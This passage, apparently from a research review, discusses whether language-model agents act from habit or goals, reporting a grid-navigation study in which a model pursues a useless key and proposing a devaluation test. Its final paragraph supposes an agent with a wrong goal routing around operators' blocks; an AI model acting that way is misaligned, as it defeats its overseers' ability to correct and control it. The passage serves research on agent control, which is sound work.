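Goals can also transfer to places where they make no sense. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to navigate grids made of text, without training it further.

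The model did about as well when a grid was rotated or reflected, or when the start and the goal were swapped. This is good evidence that it had not memorised particular movements, but its task stayed the same throughout. None of these changes made reaching the goal worthless, as a devaluation test would.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up 17% of the time. It made few wrong moves, but 75% of them were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of attempts.

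Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games. The prompt explained what keys were for, so the model had the information it needed to ignore this one. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on keys and chests made a similar mistake after learning from reward, so a misplaced goal can come from text or reward.

The researchers also tried to read the model's plans from its internal activity. Just before it acted, they could predict its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They could predict its next five moves at best about 7% of the time, still far above chance. Editing this activity mostly failed to change the model's behaviour unless they edited every layer at once. This is much weaker evidence of planning than the edited plans in Sokoban. It does suggest that a misplaced goal can influence an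 agent that otherwise navigates quite well, which is potentially more serious than a clumsy habit.

### A devaluation test for machines

None of these studies is an outcome devaluation test like those psychologists run on rats, but Schulz and Scheuber propose one for language-model agents. Although they are interested in compulsive behaviour in people, the test would also help distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour in machines.

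The agent first learns from rewards which response to give to each cue. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenters then make one outcome worthless. They can do this silently, by no longer rewarding it during a separate phase, or openly, by announcing the change to the agent. Finally, they let the agent respond without feedback.

Researchers also ask the agent which response earns which outcome. If they can find the part of the network that links cues directly to responses, they switch it off. Two explanations of compulsive behaviour predict different results for an agent that keeps responding.

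| Explanation | When it keeps responding | Does it know what each response earns? | With the direct link switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | After brief or long training | Poorly | It still keeps responding |
| Excess habit | Only after long training | Yes | It stops |

A simple model-free agent fits neither row completely. As in the first row, it would fail after either brief or long training and have no information about outcomes. But switching off the direct link would leave it unable to choose.

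In the silent version, the agent might just unlearn the response if it could still practise it while the reward was zero. The experimenters would therefore have to deliver the outcome some other way, as they do when they feed a rat away from the lever. With GRPO, a group in which every attempt earns zero doesn't change the weights, so the agent would learn nothing about the devaluation unless the zero rewards also appeared in its input or the experimenters used a different training method.

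The text a language model learned from may also describe devaluation experiments, and the model may behave as that text describes. Schulz and Scheuber suggest giving an untrained copy a written account of the training. If that copy behaves the same way, the result may come from text rather than the training. They give the most weight to the test that switches off the direct link, because it changes the network but not its input.

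Even a clear pass on a devaluation test would not prove that the agent looks ahead. *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that a successor representation can also explain why animals respond to devaluation. Changing which response earns which outcome would help to distinguish looking ahead from using a successor representation.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a game with four made-up words. The player presses left or right for each word, and the correct responses sometimes change without warning. A player with a separate habit for each word has to relearn all four, while one that infers the change can respond correctly to a word it has not yet seen since the switch. A devaluation test could similarly train an agent on several cues for the same outcome, let it discover through one of them that the outcome is worthless,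 and then test the others.

No published study seems to have run Schulz and Scheuber's test, but its results would matter for controlling agents. If an agent kept responding after a silent change but stopped when told about it, its operators could correct the habit with an instruction. If it could explain that the outcome was worthless and still kept responding, they would need to retrain it or restrict what it could do. An agent that stopped whether or not it was told would be easier to correct when its information was out of date. But if it had learned the wrong goal, the same flexibility would help it pursue that goal after its operators blocked its usual way of reaching it.
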